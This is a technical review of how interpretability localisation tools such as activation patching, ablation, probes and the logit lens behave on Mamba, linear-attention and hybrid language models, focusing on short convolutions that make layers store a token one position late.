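# Locating computation in state-space, recurrent and hybrid language models: when tools built for attention point to the wrong place

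## How localisation tools work, and how these models pass information along

Localisation research tries to find where in a neural network a given behaviour comes from. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation in between, and researchers use its tools to identify the layer and token at which a model retrieves a fact or looks up a name. They developed most of these tools on transformers, the design behind the great majority of language models. Some newer designs move information between tokens differently, and in those models the same tools can point to the wrong place.

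*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes localisation as a standard first step before steering a model, training a monitor on its activations or editing a fact in its weights. If the location is wrong, the monitor will read activations from the wrong place.

A localisation claim is about where a model does something, and "where" can mean at least four different things. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) separates them with a task in which language models read a short dictionary, with entries such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and then a question about one of the keys. If the question is about mango, the first location is the token where the word "wood" enters the model. The second is where the model stores the pairing of mango with wood until the question comes. The third is the component that reads the value back at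 the end of the prompt. The fourth is the source of the signal that specifies which key the question named, and so determines that this component retrieves wood and not steel. Changing only that signal changes the answer but leaves the dictionary as it was.

Storage has a further sense for facts learnt in training, such as the city where the Colosseum stands, because these facts are in the weights and not in the prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes modules whose activations strongly affect the output from modules that hold the capability in their own parameters. A module of the first kind may only combine the results of earlier computation.

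The four answers differ even in a transformer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used sentences like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the ___" and replaced activations in models such as OLMo-2-13B, at one layer and one token at a time. The replacement that changed the answer was at the subject token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Both tokens are correct locations for this behaviour, but at different depths and in different senses of "location".

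### Residual stream and attention

A transformer keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Write $r_\ell$ for the residual streams of all positions after layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation,

$$r'_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}), \qquad r_\ell = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the token mixer, the part that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. For position $t$, the layer computes a score $q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}$ from its query and the key at every position $s$ up to $t$. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and position $t$ receives the weighted sum of the values.

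Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine what each one did. Only attention moves information between positions, so what a token contributed stays at its position until an attention layer carries it elsewhere. The keys and values of past tokens remain separate entries in a cache, which a researcher can alter one at a time. Because each layer also runs only once, component, layer and position are enough to identify a site, meaning the place where someone reads or changes an activation.

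### What a Mamba layer does

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) replaced attention with a fixed-size recurrent state that the layer updates once per token. Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), which means its layers update this state by a linear rule. In Mamba, the coefficients of that rule depend on the input.

At position $t$ the layer first projects the incoming residual vector into two wider vectors. One of them will serve later as a gate. The other passes through a short convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted sum of its values at the current position and the few before it (a window of four in the released models), and then through a simple nonlinear function. Call one entry, or channel, of the result $x_t$. Each channel has its own small state vector $h_t$, and the recurrence is

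$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ which part of the state is read out. Implementations add a term, $D x_t$, to the equations in the paper. It passes the current input to the output $y_t$ without going through the state. The layer then multiplies $y_t$ by the gate, projects the product back to the width of the residual stream, and adds it to the stream.

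The dependence on the input runs through a step size $\Delta_t$ that the layer computes from the current token. Gu and Dao set $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ with a learned $A$, and make $B$ and $C$ linear functions of the input. In the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, they show that the update reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. With $g_t$ near 0 the layer ignores the token and keeps its memory. At 0.9 it throws away nine tenths of everything it held. (This $g_t$ works inside the recurrence and is separate from the gate that multiplies $y_t$ afterwards.)

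Unrolling the recurrence gives the influence of an earlier token $s$ on the output at $t$:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s x_s + D x_t.$$

The factor multiplying $x_s$ plays the role of an attention weight, but the layer never computes it as a separate quantity, and it depends on every token between $s$ and $t$. The convolution provides a second path between positions, because it can pass a token's content to the next position before the recurrence receives it.

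In both transformers and Mamba models, a researcher who replaces the residual stream at every position after a given layer determines everything computed in the layers above it. The designs differ when the researcher intervenes on information passed between tokens instead of between layers. At token 500, each transformer layer has a cache with a separate entry for each of the 500 tokens. A Mamba layer has one fixed-size state that combines information from all 500 tokens, plus the last few inputs to its convolution, so there is no separate entry for token 37 that the researcher could remove.

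### Linear attention, hybrids and loops

Linear attention reaches a similar memory from the other side. Without the softmax, the output of attention at position $t$ is $\sum_s (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$, and the same sum regroups as $(\sum_s v_s k_s^{\top})\, q_t$. The bracket is a matrix $S_t$ that the layer can update with each token, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, so it no longer needs the separate keys and values. Gu and Dao accordingly class linear attention as a degenerate linear SSM. Gated DeltaNet, the version in several current models, adds a decay $\alpha_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$:

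$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Before the layer writes a new value under a key, it removes some of what the memory already held under that key, so a write at one token can change what an earlier token stored. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet both write at position $t$ before they read at $t$, so the memory already includes the token at $t$ when that read happens. Designs with a delayed write do the read first.

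A hybrid model combines recurrent layers, either SSM or linear-attention, with a smaller number of softmax-attention layers. This saves memory because the attention cache grows with the length of the text and a recurrent state does not. A fixed-size state loses exact details, but the few attention layers can still retrieve them from the cache. Localisation therefore has to cover two kinds of memory in one model, and the layer that retrieves an item may depend on a different kind of layer to prepare the query.

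Looped models apply the same group of layers several times, feeding the output of one pass into the next. Four layers run eight times perform thirty-two layers of computation with only four layers of weights. "Layer 3" then refers to eight sites, so identifying a site requires an iteration number as well as a layer and a position. Deleting layer 3 from the weights removes all eight sites, while replacing an activation can be limited to one.

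### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, and the corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation affected the answer.

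The usual yardstick is the logit difference $LD$, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $LD$ is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching one MLP output brings it to 2.5. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. Values can also fall outside that range, and Barez and colleagues warn that such scores become hard to interpret when the denominator is close to zero.

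Patching results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a transformer, to locate factual recall. Adding random noise to the subject's embedding produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in a different subject produced a peak that hardly stood out. Across settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside the conditions it was trained on. Even in a transformer, then, the location that patching identifies can be an artefact of the corruption method.

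The results of activation patching also depend on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which patches clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which patches corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the site is necessary. The paper gives the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains everything upstream of it, and sufficiency tests tend to favour the last component in a circuit for this reason.

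Researchers who patch one position implicitly assume that the patch changes only the information passed on from that position. This is nearly true in attention, where a new input at token 5 changes that token's key and value but leaves the rest of the cache unchanged, although the softmax redistributes its weights. In Mamba, the same patch changes $A_5$, which multiplies everything the state holds from tokens 1 to 4. A large effect may therefore mean that the patched token carries the information, or that it controls how much information from earlier tokens survives.

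Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. If patching either of two sites alone adds 0.5 to the logit difference, patching both need not add 1. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for one idealised kind of connection, single-site patching misses 30 per cent of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions when two sites are involved, and 71 per cent when five are. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, the mean-square signal from the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large when both sites changed at once.

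Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average or a value from another input, and then measures how the model's behaviour changes. It needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the component was doing, not just the part under study. It also misleads when other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, making the original head look less important than it was. In a transformer, zeroing one token's cached key and value in one layer removes what that layer could read from that token and leaves neighbouring tokens intact. Zeroing a recurrent state at token 50 erases what it held about all fifty tokens, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

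A transplant tests whether an activation from a donor prompt makes the model give the donor prompt's answer. It is activation patching with a stricter standard, because the output has to change to that specific answer, not just get worse.

### Path patching and attribution patching

Path patching restricts a patch to one connection, such as the one from component A to component B, whereas an ordinary patch to A affects everything downstream of it. This distinguishes a case where A acts on the output through B from one where A acts directly and B merely amplifies the effect. The method needs a list of connections. In a transformer, all information travels along the residual stream within a position and through attention between positions, and the link from token 3 to token 9 has its own entry in the attention matrix. A recurrent layer has no such link. Its connections run from each state to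 the next, so information from token 3 reaches token 9 through five intermediate states, mixed with everything else they carry. The experimenter must either patch the whole state or use the unrolled equation to subtract token 3's contribution.

Both kinds of patching need a separate run for every site, which becomes slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an activation $a$ and a metric $M$ such as the logit difference, the estimate is

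$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

and Barez and colleagues give its cost, for connections between components, as two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula treats the model as a straight line between the two values. That is only an approximation in a transformer, and repeated multiplication makes it worse. Take a memory that keeps a fraction 0.99 of its strength at each token. After fifty tokens 0.61 remains. If the fraction drops to 0.90, almost nothing remains, a true loss of 0.60. The gradient at 0.99 predicts a loss of 2.75, which is more than four times too large and more than there was to lose. Errors of that size can reorder a ranking of sites.

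Attribution can also mean, more broadly, any score of how much each input or component contributed to the output, whether computed from gradients or by splitting the output into a sum.

### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier or threshold that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations at a given site. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that site, but not that the model uses it there, since it may be left over from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by learning arbitrary patterns. To check for this, researchers often train the same probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, known as selectivity.

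A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret outside transformers. In a transformer, whatever a later layer can learn from a position has to be in that position's residual stream, so the stream is the right place to probe. In a recurrent model, a running count could build up inside the state without appearing in any token's residual vector until a later $C_t$ reads it out. A probe on the residual stream would miss the count before then, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had not been counting.

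The logit lens passes an intermediate residual vector through the model's output layer to show which token the model would predict if computation stopped at that point. This relies on middle layers using the same format as the final layer. That is only partly true of transformers, so a later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. In a hybrid model, the format may change wherever the layer type changes. When Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off at successive depths, they found that retrieval accuracy could rise and fall between attention layers. They suggest that the output layer may be unable to decode some of the intermediate vectors. The lens cannot be applied to the recurrent state itself, which has a different shape from the residual stream and so cannot be fed into the output layer.

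### Hybrids in current use

These differences affect models now in use. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 (Marie, 2026, *Qwen3.5*), scales the hybrid design to 397 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues report that it has three linear-attention layers for each softmax layer, so the 9-billion-parameter version has 24 linear-attention layers and 8 softmax layers, and the 27-billion-parameter version has 48 and 16. According to MindStudio's *Qwen3.5 Simulation Support Design Document*, the linear-attention layers also contain a short convolution with its own buffer of recent inputs. Each of these layers can therefore hold information about a recent token in two places.

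IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM releases Granite 4 series of Mamba-Transformer language models* (2025). Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* reports that the hybrid versions have nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. The two hybrids that Zeng and colleagues examined have four attention layers out of forty. These hybrids also omit positional encoding, which normally tells attention the order of the tokens, on the grounds that Mamba layers preserve order by reading in sequence. Removing a Mamba layer from Granite may therefore also deprive the attention layers above it of information about token order, and an ablation would count that loss as part of the layer's role.

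Granite 4.1 went back to a dense transformer, according to DataNorth's *IBM Releases Granite 4.1* (2026), but Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear are hybrids. Localisation tools are not yet well adapted to such models. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem, including how a recurrent model's state stores information and how to trace a causal effect across state updates. The survey also describes techniques that researchers have adapted to Mamba and similar models, with varying success.

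### When a location counts as wrong

Because "where" has four meanings, two findings can name different sites without conflicting. From here on, we call a location wrong if intervening there fails to control the behaviour as claimed but intervening at another site succeeds.

In the dictionary task, Zeng and colleagues silenced blocks of linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy fell to 0.01 when they silenced the first block and stayed at 1.00 when they silenced the fifth. Yet transplanting the first block's output at the final position, from a prompt about a different key, never produced the other prompt's answer, while transplanting the fifth block's output did so in 99 per cent of pairs. The model needs the first block to answer at all, but that block does not decide which entry the model retrieves, so anyone using ablation to find what decides the answer would pick the wrong block.

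The criterion requires that an intervention fail at the site the tool identified and succeed at another. If intervening on any single site fails to control the behaviour, the computation may be spread over several sites, or the intervention may be too crude to change it. In either case, the computation's location is unknown, and the tool has not been shown to be wrong.

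## Short convolutions that store a token one position late

The short convolution in a Mamba layer spans only a few tokens, and in trained models it can make the layer store a word at the position of the next token. Patching the word's own position inside the layer then has no effect.

### A layer with one channel

Take a layer with one channel and one number of state. Leave out the gate, the nonlinearity and the direct path $Dx_t$, and set $B_t = C_t = 1$. Write $u_t$ for the layer input at position $t$ and $x_t$ for the SSM input, which is what the convolution passes on to the recurrence. Let the convolution give weight 0 to the current token and weight 1 to the previous one, and let the state keep 0.9 of its value at each step:

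$$x_t = 0 \cdot u_t + 1 \cdot u_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y_t = h_t.$$

Now put a name with value 1 at position 3 and zeros everywhere else.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input $u_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSM input $x_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State $h_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The name enters the layer at position 3, but the state is still 0 after that position. It is 1 after position 4 and has decayed to 0.81 by position 6, where we suppose the model needs the name.

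Suppose the corrupted prompt has a different name at position 3, with value 0, so that the output at position 6 is 0 instead of 0.81. Patching the clean layer input at position 3 into the corrupted run restores the output to 0.81, an effect of 1 on the usual scale. Patching the SSM input at position 3 has an effect of 0, because that activation is 0 in both runs. At position 4, patching the SSM input has an effect of 1, while patching the layer input has an effect of 0.

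So the correct position to overwrite is 3 before the convolution and 4 after it. A researcher who traced the name to position 3 in the residual stream and then tried to overwrite it at position 3 inside the SSM would see no change, and might conclude that this layer does not store names.

Real filters may mix the two tokens. If the convolution gave each a weight of 0.5, the output at position 6 would be 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.77, and patching the SSM input would restore 47 per cent of that output at position 3 and 53 per cent at position 4. With all the weight on the current token, there would be no shift. Training sets these weights, so only experiments can show whether real models delay what they store. In a full Mamba layer, the SSM input also sets the decay, so a shifted name controls both how much the layer forgets at position 4 and what it writes there.

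### Names in mamba-370m

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found such a shift in mamba-370m, a pretrained model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. They studied indirect object identification, a task researchers had already examined closely in GPT-2 small. In their version, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should continue with "Lucas". They chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the task well, with about 96 per cent accuracy. They used prompts with three names because two-name prompts were so easy that they gave misleading results.

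Three experiments pointed to layer 39. The first patched corrupted activations into the clean run at one layer input and one token position at a time, and layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The second zeroed each layer's output. About half the layers could be removed this way with little loss of accuracy, but layers 0 and 39 could not.

The third experiment tested which layers have to move information between tokens. It fed the convolution in every layer with activations from the corrupted prompt, which cut both routes between positions because the SSM receives its input from the convolution. It then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 0.9. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of them, so layer 0 matters mostly for what it does to each token in place.

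Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first saw signs of a shift in layer 39 when they compared what each token added to the recurrent state with the state at other positions. The contributions that lasted came from the token after each name. The researchers warned against relying on this comparison because it is a correlation. It also left two explanations open. An earlier layer might have copied each name into the next token's residual stream for layer 39 to store, or the convolution in layer 39 might have fetched the name from one position back.

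The convolution's output is a sum of terms, or slices, one for each relative position, so they patched the slices separately to distinguish these possibilities. In the worked layer, the slices at position 4 are $0 \cdot u_4$ and $1 \cdot u_3$. At the position after the name, the current-token slice would matter if an earlier layer had moved the name, and the previous-token slice would matter if layer 39 moved it. The result favoured the previous-token slice, so layer 39 moves the name.

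They then used this position to control the model. They averaged layer 39's SSM input at the token after the name over 50 to 100 examples, separately for each name and each of the five places where a name occurs in the prompt. Overwriting the activation with another name's average worked adequately. Subtracting the old name's average and adding the new name's worked better, and gave the new name a higher logit than the old one more than 95 per cent of the time.

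Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but they fitted the fourth and fifth places, where a name appears for the second time, much less well. The convolution might have caused this by including the full stop before the second sentence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the slice for three tokens back, one of four, was always zero, probably because of a bug in the code that trained Mamba, so the convolution covers only the current token and the two before it. They argue that the convolution cannot distinguish a name in the fifth place from one in the third, so some earlier layer must mark second mentions. The zero slice also limits any shift in this model to two positions, although the nominal window would allow three.

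For names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, the lasting contribution came from the position after the first piece. That position is the last token of a two-piece name and the middle token of a three-piece name. For a one-piece name, it is the token after the name. Reading the last token of the name, as researchers often do to find a subject in a transformer, would therefore find this position only for two-piece names. The only evidence here is the similarity comparison, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other layers may handle the remaining pieces.

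### What the favourable verdict on circuit tools rests on

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took their results as initial evidence that circuit tools work well on Mamba. The shift could have misled them, depending on where each experiment intervened.

| Experiment | Activation changed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Patching by layer and position | Layer input | Each token in turn |
| Removing a layer | Layer output | All tokens |
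| Cutting movement between tokens | Convolution input | All tokens |
| Finding the source of the shift | Separate convolution slices | Each token in turn |
| Replacing a name | SSM input | The token after the name |

The first three experiments act before the convolution or on the whole layer's output, so a shift inside the layer cannot affect their results. The same is true of their automated search, edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between layer outputs and later layer inputs. This search can correctly identify that layer 39 receives names at the names' own positions, but the result would be the same if the convolution shifted nothing. They saw the shift again only when they gave each convolution slice its own connection and pruned the graph from this search with ACDC, a second tool that tests connections one by one. The pruned circuit still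 reached 88 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts.

Replacing a name is the experiment that would have gone wrong if the researchers had edited at the name's own position, as is usual in a transformer. They had to choose which position to edit in the convolution's output, and they chose the token after the name because earlier tests had shown that the name was stored there. Edits at that position succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. The conclusion holds for tools applied at layer boundaries, and for tools applied inside a layer once someone has measured the offset.

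Even when the offset is known, "the position of the name in layer 39" is ambiguous. The layer takes in each name at the name's own token and writes it to the state one token later. When the layer's output was patched at each position, however, only the final token of the prompt mattered. Removing every connection from layer 39 at the other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

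### Induction in mamba-130m

The same offset appears in a smaller model on a different task. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied induction in mamba-130m, which has 24 layers. In induction, the model continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after a text of the form A B … A. They used path patching on 128 random sequences per condition, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences of A, and measured the change in the logit of B.

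Wang and colleagues began with the recurrent states just before the second A. Replacing the state in layer 17 with one from a prompt that had a different B lowered the logit by 8.1 to 10.2. Layer 20 had the next largest effect, lowering it by 0.7 to 2.0. They describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, though layer 12 had an effect of about 2 when the gap was 64 or 128 tokens.

They then moved back through layer 17, first to the SSM's input and then to the convolution's input. The table gives the range of logit changes across the five gaps.

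| Activation patched in layer 17 | Token that differs | Patch at A | Patch at B | Patch at the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution input | B | 0.0 | −15.2 to −9.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Convolution input | A | −11.4 to −8.3 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| SSM input | B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −16.8 to −9.1 |

Layer 17, the worked example, shows this pattern in a model trained on ordinary text. Information about B enters the convolution at B's own position, and patching the convolution input there has a large effect. After the convolution, patching the SSM input at B changes nothing, but patching it at the next token lowers the logit by at least 9. An earlier layer did not cause this shift, because patching the convolution input at the token after B has almost no effect, which shows that the information had not reached that token when layer 17 began.

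Wang and colleagues write in one passage that the information enters the SSM at the token after B, but in a later one that it enters at B. The patching results support the token after B. In a test on indirect object identification, they again found the effect at the token after each name.

By the criterion set out earlier, B is the wrong location for the write into layer 17's state, because intervening at B fails and intervening one token later succeeds. B is still the right location for the layer's input. A claim that "the model stores the pair at B" can therefore be judged only if it specifies the activation as well as the token.

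### How a transformer shifts a token

Transformers also move information by one position when they do induction, such as predicting B after the second A in the sequence A B … A. An attention head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about A from A's position to B's. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position that follows the first A and copies B to the output.

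This movement is easier to locate in an attention head than in Mamba's convolution. An attention head computes a weight for every pair of positions in every prompt, so a previous-token head shows up as a line just below the diagonal of its attention pattern. Mamba's convolution applies the same learned weights to every prompt and produces no such pattern. Its weights are also hard to interpret directly because they are mixed up with the linear maps on either side, as Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*.

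The other difference is where the result goes. The previous-token head adds its output to the residual stream at B, where later layers can use it and researchers can probe or patch it, and B's own content stays at B. In Mamba, the convolution and the write to the state happen within one layer, and both A and B are in the SSM input at the token after B. The residual stream at that token contains neither of them when the layer begins. Someone who inspects only the residual stream between layers will see A and B at their own positions and, later, the answer at the second A, but no trace of the intermediate step.

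### Associative recall and the missing intermediate step

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, show how this can mislead a comparison between architectures. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, given pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 and then the key C, a model has to answer 3. Each prompt had 32 pairs, and the vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values. In the main experiment, all models had two layers.

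They changed the relevant key in the prompt, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original activations at the input to the second layer, at one position at a time. If restoring the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer has attached the key to its value there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the final key, the query, brings it back, the first layer has already retrieved the answer by itself. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval. For the widest models, the probability of the correct answer in per cent was:

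| Architecture | No intervention | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is the linear-attention design that Gated DeltaNet extends. Two other designs, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned the task. Taken at face value, the table suggests that attention and Based use induction, while Mamba uses a different mechanism within a single layer. This reading fits the results for one-layer models, where Mamba reached 96 per cent accuracy and attention and Based failed.

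To look inside Mamba's layers, Arora and colleagues changed the key again, but this time restored the output of the short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the next key, the token after the value. In A 2 C 3, the link between A and 2 forms at C. In the tenth, the information was carried to the value instead, in the second layer. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that Mamba does use induction: the convolution associates the key with the value, and the SSM retrieves the value later.

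The first experiment missed this because it intervened between layers, while the association forms within one, and because it tested the value's position, while most of the models used the position after it. Intervening inside the layer at the value's position would still have missed the association in nine models out of ten. These are tiny models trained only on recall, so on their own they are weak evidence about language models. But Wang and colleagues found the same position in a model trained on ordinary text, which makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of the task.

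The convolution was necessary for this task. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with narrower windows. The models failed with no convolution or a window of one token, and performance jumped when the window grew to two.

They also designed a harder task, associative treecall, in which a grammar generates the text and a key need not stand next to its value. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, reaching 93.4 per cent at the largest size, slightly ahead of Based. But its mechanism changed to the two-layer induction that attention uses, with most of the performance now recovered by restoring activations at the value's position. Training without the convolution had moved the association to that position, where a transformer researcher would have looked for it. A model retrained this way shows what Mamba can do without a convolution, but it is a poor guide to where the standard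 version stores information.

### What happens when the convolution is gone

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which many current hybrids use for their recurrent layers, keep the short convolution, so they could also store a token one position late. But the patching studies that measured this delay inside a layer covered only the original Mamba.

Mamba-3 drops the convolution. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, replaced it with a recurrence that takes in two tokens at each step. Leaving out a rotation of the state that they also introduced, and writing $w_t = B_t x_t$ for what token $t$ contributes, it is

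$$h_t = \alpha_t\,\bigl[h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,w_{t-1}\bigr] + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t\,w_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the decay and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the current token and the previous one. With $\lambda_t = 1$ this is the Mamba-2 update. Lahoti and colleagues describe the two input terms as a convolution of width two inside the recurrence. Together with learned constants added to $B$ and $C$, it made the separate convolution unnecessary. A 440-million-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.72 without the old convolution and 15.85 with it.

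The new rule can still delay a token, and it does so in trained models. Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, trained models with 187 million parameters under four versions of the rule. In every version, some heads (groups of channels that share a decay) in early layers, with a memory shorter than two tokens, gave most of their weight to the previous token and kept the current one out.

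They need a small $\lambda$ to keep the current token's weight low. If the decay is constant and there is no rotation, that weight is proportional to $\lambda$, and an input $m$ tokens back has weight proportional to $\alpha^m$. Chang and colleagues prove that with $\lambda = 1/2$ the previous token can receive at most 4/9 of the total squared weight. With $\lambda = 0$ the previous token's share is $1 - \alpha^2$, which is 0.86 for a head whose memory lasts about one token.

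Heads that could learn the current token's weight learned values close to zero. When Chang and colleagues fixed that weight at one half, the heads instead learned to make $B_t$ and $C_t$ nearly perpendicular for each token. The read at a position then retrieves almost nothing of what the layer wrote there, though later reads can still retrieve it.

The released Mamba-3 models depend on keeping the current token out of the state. When Chang and colleagues reset $\lambda$ to one half in a single early layer in each of four models, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. In the model with 443 million parameters, accuracy fell by 18.8 points with the reset, and by 18.9 points when they changed only the weight of the current token and left past tokens as they were.

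These mechanisms produce the same lag in the output but require different interventions. We again assume that a name enters at position 3, and we ignore the direct path from input to output.

| Mechanism | Name first in the state | Name first in the output | SSM input to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, all convolution weight on the previous token | After position 4 | Position 4 | Position 4 |
| Mamba-3, $\lambda = 0$ | After position 4 | Position 4 | Position 3 |
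| Mamba-3, $\lambda = 1/2$, $B_3$ perpendicular to $C_3$ | After position 3 | Position 4 | Position 3 |

The delay comes before the SSM input in Mamba but after it in Mamba-3, so a researcher who patched the SSM input one token late, as in Mamba, would miss the name in Mamba-3. With $\lambda = 0$, the name enters the state only at position 4, so the layer has to hold it outside the state for one step. Replacing the state after position 3 would leave the name untouched.

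These heads retain information for only about two tokens, so they probably work more like a transformer's previous-token head, passing a token to its neighbour's residual stream for later layers to use. This evidence therefore does not show that Mamba-3 keeps names in long-term memory one position late. Chang and colleagues measured prediction loss and final-word accuracy, but did not trace a name or a repeated pair through the model. It is still unknown whether the offset that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found has a counterpart in the Mamba-3 heads that retain information for longer.

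### Why the delay exists

Neither 2024 paper explains the shift. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left the question to future work. Wang and colleagues noted that Mamba could in theory write B without a delay, but said they did not know what the delay was for.

Later work explains part of it. Koren and colleagues worked out how a simplified one-layer Mamba can solve associative recall. In their account, the convolution copies and shifts: at each position $\tau$ it places the previous token $x_{\tau-1}$ beside the current one $x_\tau$. The layer uses the previous token as the key and stores the current token under it. When a query $q_t$ arrives, the output is

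$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,\langle x_{\tau-1}, q_t \rangle,$$

and if all keys are distinct, only the value that followed the matching key survives. The weights of a trained linear model matched this structure almost exactly. A block with only an SSM and a convolution of width two recalled nearly perfectly, and failed completely once they removed the convolution.

This explains why a layer that does recall by itself needs the convolution, since the key and the value must be brought together before the write, but not why some models write one token late. In the circuit of Koren and colleagues, the write happens at the value's own position, while in Wang and colleagues' model, and in most of those that Arora and colleagues trained, it happens one token later. A two-token window could not produce that delay, because at the token after the value it no longer reaches the key. Models with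 such a window still solve the task, so recall does not require the delay, and its presence in models with wider windows has some other cause.

Chang and colleagues show how Mamba-3's heads exclude the current token and how much damage results when it is included, but they address only short-memory heads and do not explain why a long-lived memory should lag.

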